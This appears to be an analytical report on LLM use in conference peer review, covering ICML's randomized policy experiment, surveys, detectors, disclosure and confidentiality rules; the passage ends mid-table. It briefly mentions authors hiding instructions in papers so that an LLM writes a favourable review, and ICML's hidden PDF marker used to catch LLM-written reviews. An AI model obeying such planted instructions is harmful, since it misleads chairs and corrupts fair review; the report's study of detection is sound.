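Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper or allow either one. Authors required it for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, and those who did also had to be willing to review under it. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% were happy with either. Each reviewer then followed one policy for every paper they reviewed.

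Within these preferences, ICML randomized both papers and reviewers:

- **Papers.** The authors of 16,877 papers had allowed the permissive policy. ICML switched a random 1,686 of these to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 as they were.
- **Reviewers.** Some reviewers accepted either policy and had only papers that allowed the permissive one. ICML randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. This produced 940 papers with at least one review from each group, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper.

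Two problems weaken the comparison between papers that stayed permissive and papers that were switched. Papers that stayed permissive could still get conservative-policy reviewers, and permissive-policy reviewers wrote roughly 34,000, or only about 60%, of the reviews these papers received. The two groups also had different pools of reviewers. A switched paper could not go to anyone assigned the permissive policy, so it was more likely to get a reviewer who disliked LLMs or one of the 486 people whom area chairs recruited during the reviewing period, all of whom had to follow the ban.

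The comparison of reviewers avoids both problems, but it is smaller and covers only people who didn't mind which policy they got.

### What the policies changed

The table gives the results of both comparisons. The last column shows how much higher permissive-policy reviews were, on average, than conservative-policy reviews of the same paper.

| Outcome | Papers switched to conservative | Papers left permissive | Difference within the same paper |
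|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The policies made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. With this many papers, the margin of error on the acceptance rates is about two percentage points, so a large effect on decisions is very unlikely but a small one is possible.

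Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, or roughly 200 characters, which is about two sentences. Reviewers might have written more because an LLM expanded their wording or because they had more to say.

Area chairs rated the quality of reviews without being told which policy the reviewer had followed. They rated reviews slightly higher for papers left under the permissive policy, by 0.08 points, where one point is a typical spread in a chair's ratings. Review length may explain part of this gap, since it fell to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and padding alone had raised ratings in the NeurIPS experiment. Differences in who reviewed the papers may explain some of the rest. The gap vanished in a comparison between reviewers of the same paper, but that comparison had a margin of error of about 0.1 and could easily have missed an improvement of 0.08.

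### Why this is the effect of a rule

ICML randomly assigned reviewers permission to use an LLM, but many ignored the rule they were given or did not use an LLM when allowed. The results therefore do not show that using an LLM has no effect on a review.

If a rule affects reviews only by changing whether people use an LLM, then:

effect of the rule = (change in the share of reviewers who use an LLM) × (average effect of using one)

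If using an LLM raised the score a reviewer gives by half a point, but the rule changed the behaviour of only one reviewer in eight, average scores would rise by about 0.06. The margin of error in the within-paper comparison was 0.07, so the experiment would probably not have detected an increase that small.

Kim and colleagues ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, it classified 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, against 35.4% under the permissive policy. By that measure, the choice of policy changed about 13% of reviews. The results are compatible with LLM use raising or lowering scores by as much as half a point on the six-point scale.

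The survey suggests a much larger change. Only 22.5% of conservative-policy reviewers reported using an LLM, compared with 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers. If those figures were right, the experiment would rule out an effect on scores of more than about 0.1 points. But the survey may overstate the change, because reviewers under the ban had a reason to deny using an LLM, even anonymously. The two groups of respondents may also have differed from the start, since ICML assigned only 1,920 of its reviewers to a policy at random. Pangram can understate the change, because it can't detect a reviewer who asked an LLM questions about a proof and then wrote every word of the review. The real change in behaviour is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

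The experiment is informative only about people whose behaviour the rule changed. Reviewers who would have an LLM write the whole review under either policy contribute equally to both groups, so their effect cancels out. The experiment therefore helps conference organisers choose between these two rules by showing what to expect from limited permission, but it doesn't show whether letting LLMs write whole reviews is harmless.

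### What reviewers said they did

The survey ran for two weeks in July 2026 and received 1,486 responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of the reviewers, 50.5% had used an LLM. Among those who had, 73.8% had used it to polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to review related work.

The permissive policy allowed all three uses, but 36.5% of reviewers under it also reported at least one forbidden use. Many reported uses the policy didn't address.

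| Use | Share of permissive-policy reviewers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' response | 15.3% | Not addressed |
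| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |
| Combining the views of several reviewers | 4.5% | Not addressed |

The most common of these, checking technical correctness, shows how hard it is to separate assistance from judgment. Asking an LLM whether step four of a proof follows from step three looks like asking a clarifying question, but if the answer is no, the LLM has identified a weakness, which is forbidden. Careful checking is also one of the things AI reviewers do best, so a rule that left reviewers unsure whether it was allowed may have discouraged one of the most valuable uses.

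Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use blamed heavy workloads, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed. Some felt that they no longer fully owned their review, and one may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Clearer rules would probably solve only part of the problem, because an overloaded reviewer may know exactly what the policy forbids and do it anyway.

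Among reviewers who used an LLM, 76.3% said it had saved them time and 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, while 12.5% said reviewing had taken longer. Of those who answered, 83.7% said they had checked the LLM's output very or extremely carefully. It is hard to know how accurate these self-reports are. For instance, 57.2% said the LLM had made them more confident in their evaluations, yet reviewers in the experiment were no more confident under the permissive policy than under the ban.

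Less than a tenth of the program committee responded to the survey, and 41.0% of the reviewers who did reported winning ICML's Gold award, which went to 25% of all reviewers. The survey also excluded people whom ICML had caught breaking the rules. For both reasons, the true rates of forbidden use may be higher. However, reweighting the answers to correct for the excess of Gold reviewers hardly changed the results.

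Area chairs had no specific guidance on LLMs, and 46.9% of those who responded had used one. Apart from polishing text, they mostly used LLMs to combine the views of different reviewers. This could matter more than anything a single reviewer does, because the area chair's recommendation draws on all the reviews.

### What they think LLMs should be allowed to do

Of the reviewers who had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned ICML's policy as a reason. Respondents could give several reasons, and 22.2% wanted to preserve their independent judgment, 21.5% distrusted LLMs, and 12.2% didn't need one. Another reason, given by 11.8%, was that peer review was a job for people however good LLMs became.

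Kim and colleagues also asked all respondents which tasks reviewers should be allowed to use LLMs for, if all reviewers obeyed the rules. Polishing text, understanding the paper and reviewing related work got the most support, including from people who had not used an LLM. Drafting reviews, identifying strengths and weaknesses, and assessing originality and significance got much less. In every group, at least 93% would allow at least one task.

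These preferences roughly match what LLMs do well and badly, though the main uncertainty is how well LLMs do technical checking. The preferences also closely match the permissive policy, which may have influenced the answers.

Respondents were more divided on AI reviews. When asked whether ICML should try adding labelled AI reviews, as AAAI had done, 22.2% wanted them for every paper, 31.7% wanted them only for authors who opted in, 29.9% were against the idea, and the rest were unsure.

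### The AI Review Lottery

In an earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) linked LLM use to higher scores and more acceptances. They analysed all 28,028 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and used the detector GPTZero to estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. About half of the papers received at least one such review.

Among reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted reviews had scores that were 0.14 points higher on average than human ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the scores of an AI-assisted review and a human one differed, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

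To study acceptance, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. If a paper had human scores of 5 and 6 plus an AI-assisted review, its match would be a paper on a similar topic with human scores of 5, 6 and any third score. Papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than their matches. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the gap was 4.9 points.

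This method controls fairly well for the quality of the paper, but not for differences between reviewers. Those who use an LLM may be busier, less expert or more lenient than their colleagues, and might have given higher scores even without it. Russo Latona and colleagues also note that they couldn't distinguish reviewers who polished their own text from those who pasted in a review written entirely by an LLM.

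### How both results could hold

The simplest explanation is that scores rise when an LLM writes the whole review, but not when it only polishes the reviewer's text. ICML's permissive policy allowed only milder uses, so the experiment mostly measured those, while the ICLR study mixed all uses together.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) provides some evidence for this. When GPT-4o reviewed ICLR 2025 papers on its own, it rated nearly all of them between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. Human reviewers whose text showed signs of LLM use were much better at telling good papers from bad. These reviewers gave about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than other reviewers to papers that a third reviewer had rated 3 or lower, but the gap disappeared for better papers. This would make sense if some of them had adopted the LLM's generous score and others had used the LLM only for wording.

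Differences between reviewers could also produce the ICLR result. Sharma and colleagues found another association that could mislead in this way. Among papers with similar review scores, those whose meta-review showed signs of LLM use had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o wrote the meta-reviews, it accepted only 19.1% of a sample of 230 papers, of which ICLR had accepted 46.5%. Since GPT-4o was harsher than the chairs, using an LLM is unlikely to have made them more lenient. Chairs may instead ask for help more often when they are writing up an acceptance.

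The ICML and ICLR results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Judging by Pangram's results, papers under ICML's permissive policy had on average about 0.8 more reviews with AI-written text than the switched papers did. If each of those reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as ICLR's data suggested, the acceptance rate for the permissive papers should have been about 2.5 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about two points. That is evidence against an effect of 3.1 points, but the ICLR estimate was uncertain and is compatible with a true effect as small as 0.4 points.

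A score shift of 0.14 points on ICLR's scale would have been far too small for ICML's experiment to detect. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of allowing LLM use because it was randomized, but it gives organisers no reason to worry less about reviewers who paste in whole LLM-written reviews.

### Judging a paper before consulting the model

Many people advise reviewers to make up their own minds before they use an LLM. One respondent to the ICML survey recommended forming all evaluations independently and using the LLM only for wording. Consulting the LLM first risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number one encounters.

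ICML's suggested workflow for the permissive policy follows this advice only in part. Reviewers were to write their summary, strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment outside the LLM, then use it to polish the review. But they could already have used it while reading the paper. If it had explained a theorem incorrectly, the judgment they wrote without it would still rest on that mistake.

No experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers anchor to an LLM's opinion of a paper. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reviewers anchor to their own first scores. In this randomized trial with 108 researchers, some participants gave a score and later revised it. The trial was designed so that the revised scores should match those of a control group if nobody anchored, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

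If reviewers don't cling to their first scores, judging a paper before consulting an LLM does little harm, because they can still change their minds when the LLM identifies a real flaw. But reviewers who easily give up a first opinion may also do so for a bad reason. Writing down a judgment first gives them something to compare with the LLM's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they will defend it.

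The best evidence on when to use an LLM comes from essay writing rather than peer review. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had people write essays that required critical thinking, and varied how much time they had and when they could use an LLM.

With enough time, people who worked alone before getting the LLM tended to write better essays than those who had it from the start. Those who got it late also showed less bias towards their own side of the argument than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. With too little time, having the LLM from the start led to better essays.

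If this carries over to peer review, forming a judgment before using an LLM is good advice for reviewers who have time to think. But reviewers short of time are the most likely to lean on an LLM. Using it from the start might even help them write a better review in the hour they have, though the review would be less their own. A conference that wants independent judgment may achieve more by assigning each reviewer fewer papers than by telling them when to open the LLM.

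### Human, AI and combined reviews

Another study suggests that people and LLMs write better reviews together than separately. Livaudais and Iourovitski presented it at the Peer Review Congress under the title *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*. In 2024, they collected reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. Each review came from a person, one of three AI systems, or a person working with one of those systems. A separate group of 73 meta-reviewers rated the quality of the reviews from 0 to 5.

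| AI system | AI alone | AI with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Humans alone scored 3.3, so every human-LLM combination scored higher than either the humans or the LLM by itself. The gain was largest for GPT-4, which was the weakest reviewer on its own, and very small for Claude.

These results deserve less weight than ICML's. The participants were a convenience sample, the analysis did not account for several reviews covering the same manuscript, and Livaudais and Iourovitski work for the company behind Symby, which performed best. The ratings also depended heavily on expectations. Meta-reviewers told that AI might be involved gave an average of 3.0, while those not told gave 3.7. That gap is larger than the one between human reviews and most of the combined ones. Yet meta-reviewers were only 39% accurate at identifying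 AI-generated reviews.

The combined reviews in this study did much better than permissive-policy reviews did at ICML, where ratings hardly changed. One likely reason is that participants in this study worked with an AI, while ICML only permitted reviewers to use one. The AI systems also evaluated the manuscripts, which ICML did not allow. The higher ratings may therefore have come from help that ICML's policy forbids, or from longer and smoother text that impressed the raters. The study did not vary whether the person or the AI assessed the manuscript first, so we can't tell from it whether the human judgments were independent.

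### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

A conference could learn much more about LLM use by providing the LLM itself. NeurIPS did this in 2026 with an interface built into OpenReview, the website where reviewers submit their reviews. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions:

1. The reviewer works without assistance.
2. The reviewer can consult the LLM freely, with minimal guidance.
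3. The reviewer can consult the LLM with more structured guidance on how to use it.

Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each belongs to. Because the researchers assign conditions separately for each paper, the same person can review one paper with the LLM and another without it. The researchers can then compare the same reviewer's work under both conditions, which removes the differences in diligence and generosity between reviewers that confound the ICLR study.

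The interface also logs every question and answer, with identities replaced by random codes. The researchers can therefore distinguish a reviewer who asked about a definition from one who asked for a list of weaknesses, which neither Pangram nor GPTZero can do. The logs might also show whether reviewers changed their assessments after the LLM disagreed with them.

The design has some gaps. Both reviewers and authors had to consent, so the participants may like LLMs more than most people do. Reviewers in the unassisted condition can still open ChatGPT in another window, and ICML's experience suggests that some will. Area chairs may again reward reviews for their length, or guess the condition from a review's style.

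NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. A ban evidently doesn't stop reviewers from using LLMs, so the comparison between free and structured use should be especially useful, because it could show whether guidance changes how they use them. A later version of the study could directly test whether it matters that reviewers form a judgment before using the LLM. It could lock the LLM for a random half of the assisted reviews until the reviewer has entered a provisional score and the reasons for it.

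## Disclosure, confidentiality and enforcement

Unless a conference provides the LLM itself, it relies on reviewers to say how they used one. Its rules must then specify what reviewers have to disclose, who can read the disclosure, and what happens as a result. Venues often merge these questions and answer only the first in detail.

### Five sets of rules

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM. For 2027, it also asks for the reviewer's original text, under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*. Elsevier, a large journal publisher, updated its policy in 2026, and *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains what the policy means for reviewers. PREreview, a website where people publish reviews of preprints, revised its rules in October, and *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes the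 changes. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets all reviewers use LLMs for 2027 and gives its reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*.

| Venue | What reviewers disclose | Who reads it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Any LLM use, including polishing | Not specified | ICLR may reject the papers of reviewers who hide it |
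| ICLR 2027 | Any use to write or edit the review, plus their original assessment and exchanges with the LLM | Senior area chairs and program chairs can read the original; authors can't | ICLR may reject a reviewer's papers if the original and the final review differ substantially |
| Elsevier | The tool, its purpose and a statement of responsibility, but not basic spelling and grammar checks | Readers of the report | No consequence mentioned |
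| PREreview | Help with ideas or structure, or with the language of a whole review | The public | A label, a public-domain licence and no credit on the reviewer's ORCID record; hiding AI use breaks the code of conduct |
| STOC 2027 | All AI use, in a section of the review | Readers of the review | No consequence mentioned |

ICLR's 2027 rule requires the most from reviewers and could give chairs the most information. If a reviewer judged a proof sound in their own notes but wrong in the final review, a chair can see that something changed the reviewer's mind. But ICLR counts a substantial mismatch as a misrepresentation, so a reviewer who changed a verdict because the LLM had found a real error could appear dishonest. The rule works for reviewers who only polish their text with an LLM, but it is poorly suited to technical checking, which is one of the things LLMs do best.

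PREreview doesn't require reviewers to disclose occasional polishing with AI, because it doesn't want readers to think less of people who write in a second language. Reviewers who use AI to translate or clean up all of their reviews must disclose it, so the exemption doesn't protect those who need the most help with English. PREreview invites them to publish in their own language instead.

### The pattern across 111 venues

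*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) collected the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Few of these venues require reviewers to disclose AI use. ICLR is the only one of the 26 top-ranked conferences that does, and among the journals only the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *Neuro-Oncology* do. The other 15 of the 18 journals that allow some AI use forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. By Fichtl and colleagues' classification, no journal both requires disclosure and forbids uploads.

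Disclosure and confidentiality rules address different risks, so neither can replace the other. A reviewer who asks an LLM about earlier work without uploading anything obeys the confidentiality rule, but the editor may never learn that the review's judgment of novelty came from an LLM.

The survey may already overstate how common bans are. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) found that Elsevier still prohibited reviewers from using AI in April 2026, but by August the publisher allowed some uses. Elsevier owns several of the journals that Fichtl and colleagues list as having a ban, including *The Lancet*. Rules for authors are loosening too. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which prohibited LLM-generated text in 2026 papers, will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it.

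### What a useful disclosure contains

The best evidence on what people want from AI disclosures comes from studying papers rather than reviews. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, surveyed 109 computer scientists and analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from ICLR and EMNLP papers. In the survey, 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, and 62% wanted to know how people had overseen it. Authors accepted responsibility in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements.

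One ICLR statement had every detail that respondents expected, but it appeared word for word in 95 submissions, so it gave readers no information specific to any one of them. Overlapping authorship did not account for the repetition.

A good disclosure is therefore too specific to copy. In a review, it should name the tool, the task, the review dimension affected and what the reviewer verified. Here are two invented disclosures for the same review:

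| Useless | Useful |
|---|---|
| "I used AI tools to assist with this review. I checked the output and take full responsibility for the content." | "After writing my assessment, I asked Claude (university licence) whether Lemma 3 follows from Lemma 2. It said the bound fails when the matrix is singular. I worked through that case by hand and agree, so I added it as weakness 2 and lowered my soundness score by a point. It also said the paper has no ablation study. There is one in Appendix C, so I ignored this. I did not use it to judge novelty or significance." |

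The useful version of the disclosure identifies which criticism the area chair should look at and states how it affected the score. It also records that the reviewer rejected one of the LLM's claims, which is better evidence of care than a statement that the reviewer was careful.

Existing disclosure templates leave out some details of how reviewers used an LLM. Elsevier's template covers the tool, the purpose and the reviewer's responsibility, but not which judgments the tool affected. Kim and colleagues suggest an "LLM usage form" for reviewers, with a sample entry about using an LLM to help verify a theorem. The entry gives the task but not the LLM's answer or whether the reviewer confirmed it.

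ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose LLM use for some tasks, such as help with proofs, and only recommends disclosure for others, such as editing for readability. Conferences could likewise require reviewers to disclose when an LLM checks a proof, searches for earlier work or suggests a criticism, but make disclosure optional for polishing, since reporting every small correction would be tedious.

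Venues could also show different parts of a disclosure to different people. Authors mainly need to know which criticisms came from an LLM, because they may be able to point out a misreading. Chairs also need to know whether the LLM influenced the score, and program chairs might want the tool's name to check that it met the privacy rules.

### Why reviewers might conceal their use

Reviewers who disclose AI use can face disadvantages that those who stay silent usually avoid. In Livaudais and Iourovitski's study, meta-reviewers gave lower ratings when told that AI might have been involved. PREreview says it doesn't want to be punitive, but an honest reviewer loses credit for the review and gets a label that a dishonest one avoids. At ICLR, reviewers who disclose even light AI editing must now submit extra documents. A purely self-interested reviewer will disclose only if the chance of being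 caught, multiplied by the penalty, outweighs these disadvantages.

Authors face much the same incentive. Li studied 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. Nine of the ten required authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth banned LLM-generated text. Only Wiley stated that using AI is not grounds for rejection, in guidance for authors that reviewers may never see. None of the ten told reviewers how to interpret a disclosure or gave authors a specific way to appeal if a reviewer held one against them.

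Li cites an experiment in which readers rated writing lower, and disagreed about it more, when AI assistance was disclosed. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not penalise disclosed assistance. However, some penalised papers in which an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them penalised papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work. A conference that adds AI reviews could therefore reward authors for playing down what the AI did.

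Li proposes that venues remove the incentive to hide LLM use by telling reviewers not to penalise disclosed use in itself, explaining how to read a disclosure, distinguishing between kinds of use, and letting authors complain about unfair treatment.

Disclosures by reviewers need somewhat different treatment. A paper contains most of the evidence for its claims, but an area chair often has to trust a reviewer's expertise. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, one editor worried that criticisms presented as expert opinion might come from an AI system. If an LLM supplied the claim that a method is unoriginal, a chair has good reason to be wary. The fairest instruction to chairs is probably to check the disclosed criticism without marking down the rest of the review. Reviewers would then have less to lose by being honest, and chairs could still use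 the disclosure.

### What happens to a manuscript given to an LLM

Reviewers receive unpublished manuscripts in confidence. If a reviewer pastes one into an outside LLM service, the provider receives a copy. Depending on the service and its settings, the provider may delete the copy soon, store it for longer or use it to train later models. The authors have no say in this and usually never find out. While the copy exists, a security breach could expose it. The risk to any one paper is probably small, but the authors bear it for the reviewer's benefit.

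Even polishing a review with an AI tool can reveal a paper's ideas. *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for the computer architecture conference ISCA, warns that a draft review can disclose a submission's contents indirectly. ISCA also expects reviewers to destroy their copies of papers afterwards, a rule it could hardly enforce once an AI tool has a copy. It therefore bans the tools completely. Elsevier lets reviewers polish their reports with AI if they leave out confidential content. This is hard to do without resorting to comments too vague to help the authors, such as "the experiments are weak", because explaining exactly why a new method fails requires describing the method.

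ICML's permissive policy let reviewers upload papers only to "privacy-compliant" LLMs, which its *LLM Policy* defines as those whose providers don't train on the data and limit how long they keep it. Institutional subscriptions, consumer accounts opted out of training and models that reviewers run themselves can all qualify. ICML admits that this definition is oversimplified. It sets no maximum storage time, for example, so a provider that kept papers for a year could meet it.

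Elsevier is stricter than ICML about both the tools reviewers use and what they may enter. It requires tools that don't retain, reuse, share or learn from reviewers' input, and still forbids reviewers to enter any part of the manuscript. The policies differ largely in whose permission counts. At ICML, authors could refuse to have their papers reviewed under the permissive policy, and ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* lists respecting such authors as one of its goals. Good privacy settings don't replace that choice, because authors may object to an LLM reading their paper even if the paper never leaks.

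ICML also had little way of knowing whether reviewers' tools qualified. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, reviewers specified the type of access for 333 of the tools they mentioned. Of these, 16.2% were enterprise or university versions, 59.2% were standard versions and 7.2% were free ones. Reviewers with standard accounts may or may not have opted out of training, so these answers don't show how many broke the rule.

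A tool hosted by the conference would solve much of the confidentiality problem. The conference could choose the provider, agree on how long it keeps the data, and tell authors before they submit. One editor on the *Generative AI in Publishing* panel argued that a secure system run by a journal or publisher would change the analysis. But hosting creates new records that need protection. NeurIPS logs reviewers' questions in its experiment, and those questions might reveal doubts or half-formed opinions. Reviewers could also ignore the official tool and use their own.

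Using a private tool does not preserve a reviewer's independent judgment. *Policy on the usage of AI by reviewers*, from the computer security conference CSF, treats confidentiality and independent judgment separately. It prohibits reviewers from pasting any part of a submission into a cloud-based tool, and it prohibits some uses even of a private system on the reviewer's own computer. Reviewers may still use AI to look up information or improve their language.

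STOC avoids the confidentiality problem for submissions by making them all public. Reviewers can then give a paper to an LLM without disclosing anything confidential, although STOC also requires the authors' consent. Reviews and committee discussions remain confidential, so a committee member who asks an outside LLM to summarise them could still breach confidentiality. STOC also no longer anonymises submissions, partly because anonymity would conflict with its other new rules. This brings back the risk that reviewers, human or AI, favour authors from famous universities.

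### ICML's hidden-marker test

ICML tested whether reviewers kept their promise not to use LLMs. It hid a marker in the PDF of each paper under the conservative policy. The marker was designed to leave a recognisable trace in a review if someone gave the PDF to an LLM and used its output. A person then checked every flagged review. Kim and colleagues report that the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000.

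Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the test caught 795 reviews by 506 people. According to Kim and colleagues, 398 of them were reciprocal reviewers, who review because they or their co-authors have submitted papers. ICML rejected 497 of the papers linked to these reciprocal reviewers. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. It did not judge the quality of the reviews.

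The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the conservative policy. In the survey, a far higher share of reviewers under that policy, 22.5%, admitted using an LLM, but that is a percentage of people, not reviews. The test caught about 4.6% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban. If 22.5% of the rest also used an LLM, ICML caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the rule.

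The real share is probably lower, since some people would not admit to breaking a rule. But the test was meant to catch only careless copying from an LLM that had received the PDF. A reviewer who asked a chatbot about a statistical term also broke the ban, but the test would not have detected it.

The same test flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on those. The ban may have discouraged some people from copying LLM output, but many reviewers chose their policy, so those under the ban may have been less keen on LLMs to begin with.

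Enforcement also affected people who had done nothing wrong. When a paper was rejected because of one co-author's review, its other authors lost their chance of publication too, and some area chairs had to find replacement reviewers. ICML had a stronger case for such a severe penalty than most venues would, because everyone under the ban had agreed to it and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had been placed under the ban.

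### What AI-text detectors can show

Most venues have no hidden marker and can only examine the finished text. Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector, estimated that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that this figure probably includes reviews that people partly wrote.

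They started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before reviewers could have used modern LLMs. They had LLMs polish these reviews, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. They then tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors classified a review as AI-generated.

| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
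| Written by an LLM without a reviewer's input | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person and polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by a person without an LLM | 0% | 1% |

The results for human reviews may be optimistic, because developers could have trained the detectors on the same public reviews. LLM-based translation also caused false alarms, so detectors could disproportionately flag reviewers who don't write in English. Reviewers who gave the LLM the paper while polishing their reviews, or didn't tell it to preserve their content, risked more false alarms too, partly because the LLM sometimes added its own points.

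An error rate of 3.1% can't by itself explain Pangram's estimate of 21%. Even if all the remaining ICLR reviews had been written by people and then polished, the true share of LLM-written reviews would still have been about 19%. A bigger uncertainty is how many reviewers had an LLM expand their notes, because a detector may classify such a review as fully AI-generated even if the reviewer chose every criticism. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much text LLMs wrote than of how many reviewers relied on an LLM for their judgments.

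A detector can be good enough to estimate roughly how many reviews come from an LLM and still be unsafe for accusing individuals, because the share of false accusations rises as LLM-written reviews become rarer. If 2,000 of 10,000 reviews came entirely from an LLM and people wrote and polished the other 8,000, a detector with Pangram's error rates would flag about 2,214 reviews, and 11% of the accusations would be false. If only 200 reviews came from an LLM, it would flag about 501, and 61% would be false.

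Saha and colleagues conclude that venues can't enforce a rule that allows only polishing. A total ban is easier to enforce fairly, because a polished review flagged as AI-generated would still break the rule. But it would prohibit some of the most widely accepted uses of LLMs.

### Policing use or punishing errors

A venue could instead hold reviewers responsible for what they submit, however they wrote it. Many respondents to the ICML survey favoured this, and some argued that unenforceable restrictions only punish honest people. Others wanted a complete ban because they expected reviewers to go beyond whatever use was allowed.

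In 2026, ICLR moved towards holding reviewers accountable. It used detectors to find suspicious reviews but left area chairs and senior area chairs to identify the bad ones. Authors could confidentially report false claims or invented references in reviews, with evidence. Reviewers who submitted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. If authors hid instructions in a paper that made an LLM write a favourable review, ICLR also held the reviewer who submitted it responsible. It treated this as collusion, even if the reviewer did not know about the instructions.

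The main advantage of holding reviewers accountable for errors is that a chair can verify an error without knowing who or what made it. An invented reference does the same harm whether it came from an LLM or a careless person. This approach also leaves reviewers free to use an LLM well.

However, a venue can't punish every mistake. If errors were independent, about half of average-length reviews would contain at least one incorrect criticism at the error rate of the top-rated human reviewers in the study of *Nature*-family papers. A correction is enough for ordinary mistakes, but severe penalties make sense for invented references, or for false claims that a reviewer refuses to correct after seeing the evidence.

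Holding reviewers accountable for errors also misses violations that produce no errors. A reviewer can upload a confidential manuscript to an LLM and get back an accurate review, or submit an LLM's bland but correct remarks without reading the paper. To protect confidentiality, venues need rules about LLM use itself, and a hosted tool would make those rules easier to follow. An area chair can check whether a reviewer has read the paper by asking a follow-up question about one of the criticisms. The reviewer could use an LLM to help answer that too, but if they still can't defend the criticism, the chair has good reason to disregard it.

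## How a venue can decide which uses to keep

Program chairs can judge most uses of LLMs by estimating what each one catches, what it gets wrong, and how long people need to tell the two apart. Rough estimates are often enough to reject a bad idea before a pilot.

### What a warning is worth

A narrow check's sensitivity is the share of flawed papers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers it flags. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, also depends on the base rate, which is how many papers have the flaw in the first place. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the check correctly flags a share *sb* of all papers and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *b*). Therefore:

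precision = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 5% of which have a certain flaw, and runs a check with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The check flags 400 of the 500 flawed papers, but also 475 of the 9,500 sound ones. Its precision is 400/875, or about 46%, so most of its warnings are wrong even though it flags only one sound paper in twenty. If each warning takes ten minutes to confirm or dismiss, people will spend about 146 hours on all 875.

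The next table keeps the same illustrative check and changes only how common the flaw is.

| Papers with the flaw | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision | Hours of checking | Checking time per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 333 | 13 minutes |
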